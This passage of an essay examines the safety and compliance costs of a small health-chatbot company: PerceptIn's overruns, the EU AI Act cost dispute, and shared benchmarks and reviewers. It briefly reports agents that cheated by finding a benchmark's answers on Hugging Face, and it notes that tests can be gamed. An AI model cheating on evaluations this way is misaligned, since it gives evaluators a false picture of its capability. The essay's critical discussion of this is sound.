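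A European city invited PerceptIn to run a pilot of its self-driving vehicles and asked how the company would reduce the risks in 40 scenarios. PerceptIn budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 to answer but used 400 days and $200,000, because each answer from its engineers led to another round of questions.

Wu and Liu also give an average compliance cost of $344,000 per deployment. The project for which PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 cost $200,000, not $344,000. The paper's other examples are a test site in China that cost $300,000 a year and preparations in Japan that cost $500,000, including marketing campaigns that PerceptIn used to win the government's confidence.

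PerceptIn's costs are a poor guide to what a chatbot company will pay. *Critical Business Decision Making for Technology Startups* (Liu, 2020) reports that it had more than 40 staff, and it needed permission to put vehicles among pedestrians. Its experience is more useful for showing how a budget fails when nobody has said which evidence will be enough. If the outside review in the high case overran by the same factor, it would take 120 staff days instead of 6 and cost an extra $57,000.

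Delay can cost more than the safety work itself. In an earlier paper, *Dilemma of the Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Landscape* (2021), Wu and Liu reported that PerceptIn's vehicles took at least eight months to reach commercial deployment after they were technically ready. Eight months without sales would cost the invented company up to $667,000 in revenue, several times its safety budget.

Wu and Liu want a single global standard. Until one exists, they want specialist firms to handle compliance for many startups. As with DNA screening, a standard would help most if it specified how much evidence is enough.

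### The dispute over the EU's estimates

The budget above leaves out the cost of legal compliance. The EU AI Act would add a good deal to that cost if the company sold its chatbot in the European Union and the law treated the chatbot as high-risk, for example as a medical device that an outside body must assess.

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies produced the best-known estimates in a study for the European Commission. They estimated that the Act's requirements would add about 17% to the cost of a high-risk system for a company that didn't already meet any of them. Wu and Liu, who consider the estimate too low, report that it came to €29,277 a year for a product that cost €170,000 to develop.

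A quality management system costs much more. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of setting one up from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, and the cost of maintaining it at €71,400 a year. CEPS republished these figures because it objected to how others had used them.

CEPS was responding to a report by Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also warned that a small or mid-sized business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system. CEPS objected that the €31 billion figure applied the 17% to all AI spending, although CEPS expected only about 10% of systems to be high-risk, and that many companies would already be doing part of the work. These objections are convincing for the economy as a whole. A later industry estimate also suggests that Mueller's figure was too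 high. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites €3.3 billion a year from the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, less than a third of the €10.9 billion a year that Mueller expected by 2025.

CEPS's reply is less convincing for a ten-person startup. CEPS suggests that Mueller reached €400,000 by adding €330,000 and €71,400. That total is a reasonable upper estimate for the first year if the company has no quality management system. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff defend leaving the cost of such a system out of the official assessment by saying that most companies making AI already have one. Large manufacturers generally do, but a young software company may well not.

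Based on CEPS's figures, such a company would pay between €264,400 and €401,400 in the first year, or 26% to 40% of a €1 million turnover. The estimates predate the Omnibus's simpler quality management rules, so the cost should now be lower. The company could also reuse some of its safety evaluation and documentation as evidence. Most startups would avoid these costs because their products are not high-risk.

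### Whether the cheaper work is good enough

A saving of two-fifths is worth little if the shared tests miss the harms that matter. A general safety test may not cover questions about a toddler's second dose of paracetamol. HealthBench and VERA-MH partly fill this gap, but HealthBench is broad and VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. A good average score on a broad test can also hide a rare but deadly mistake.

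Health startups could fill some of the gaps together. If ten companies each wrote 50 questions about their own hazards and pooled them, each would have 500. The companies would have to agree on the correct answers, and they might hesitate to show competitors which questions their chatbots had failed.

A company also needs someone who can use these free tools. An engineer running Inspect needs to know Python and how to use a command line, and some of the larger tests require up to 32 gigabytes of memory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* announced a free guide to the institute's methods, which should help with the engineering. It is harder to find someone who can tell whether a fluent answer about chest pain is dangerous.

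Small companies could share reviewers. A company with this budget needs a clinician to help with the evaluation for only 2 to 6 days a year, which is too little to employ one. Ten such companies together need 20 to 60 days, enough for a part-time post. A clinician who saw the same failure at three companies could warn the other seven, if their contracts allowed it.

Publishing a test creates a different problem, because developers can train a model to pass it. An application developer may not train the model it uses, but the supplier might have trained it to pass the test, and the startup can add instructions that fix only the model's answers to the test questions. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents even cheated without their developers' help. Instead of solving the task, they searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data.

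MLCommons reduces this risk by keeping its jailbreak prompts private. VERA-MH generates new conversations for every run, although anyone can read its personas and marking questions. Frequent updates also reduce the risk, and tests now need them anyway. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that tests meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months". But each update makes it harder for a small company to tell whether its chatbot has improved since last year or the test has changed.

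The last problem, a fault that every user of a shared tool inherits, has already occurred. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes errors that produce believable numbers and no warning, such as a program that counts the cost of a call twice. The maintainers of Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard reproduced three such errors in their own records. Tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. Hugging Face notes that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in their original form. A health chatbot that answered every question with "see a doctor" might similarly pass many safety tests without helping users.

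Once someone finds a fault in a shared tool, every user can learn about it. The leaderboard's maintainers added disclosures within five weeks of the report, so users could allow for the errors. A similar fault in one startup's private software might never be discovered.

Suppose 100 health startups each write their own test, and each test has an independent 20% chance of missing a certain hazard. On average, 20 companies miss it. If they all use a better shared test with a 5% chance of missing it, the average falls to 5, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 miss it.

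The startups can keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the danger if each adds a few questions of its own. If each company's questions independently catch the hazard half the time, the average number of companies that miss it falls to 2.5, and it becomes almost impossible for all 100 to miss it. The clinician and staff days left in the safety evaluation budget are for this work, so a company that cut them to save money would lose its main protection against faults in the shared test.
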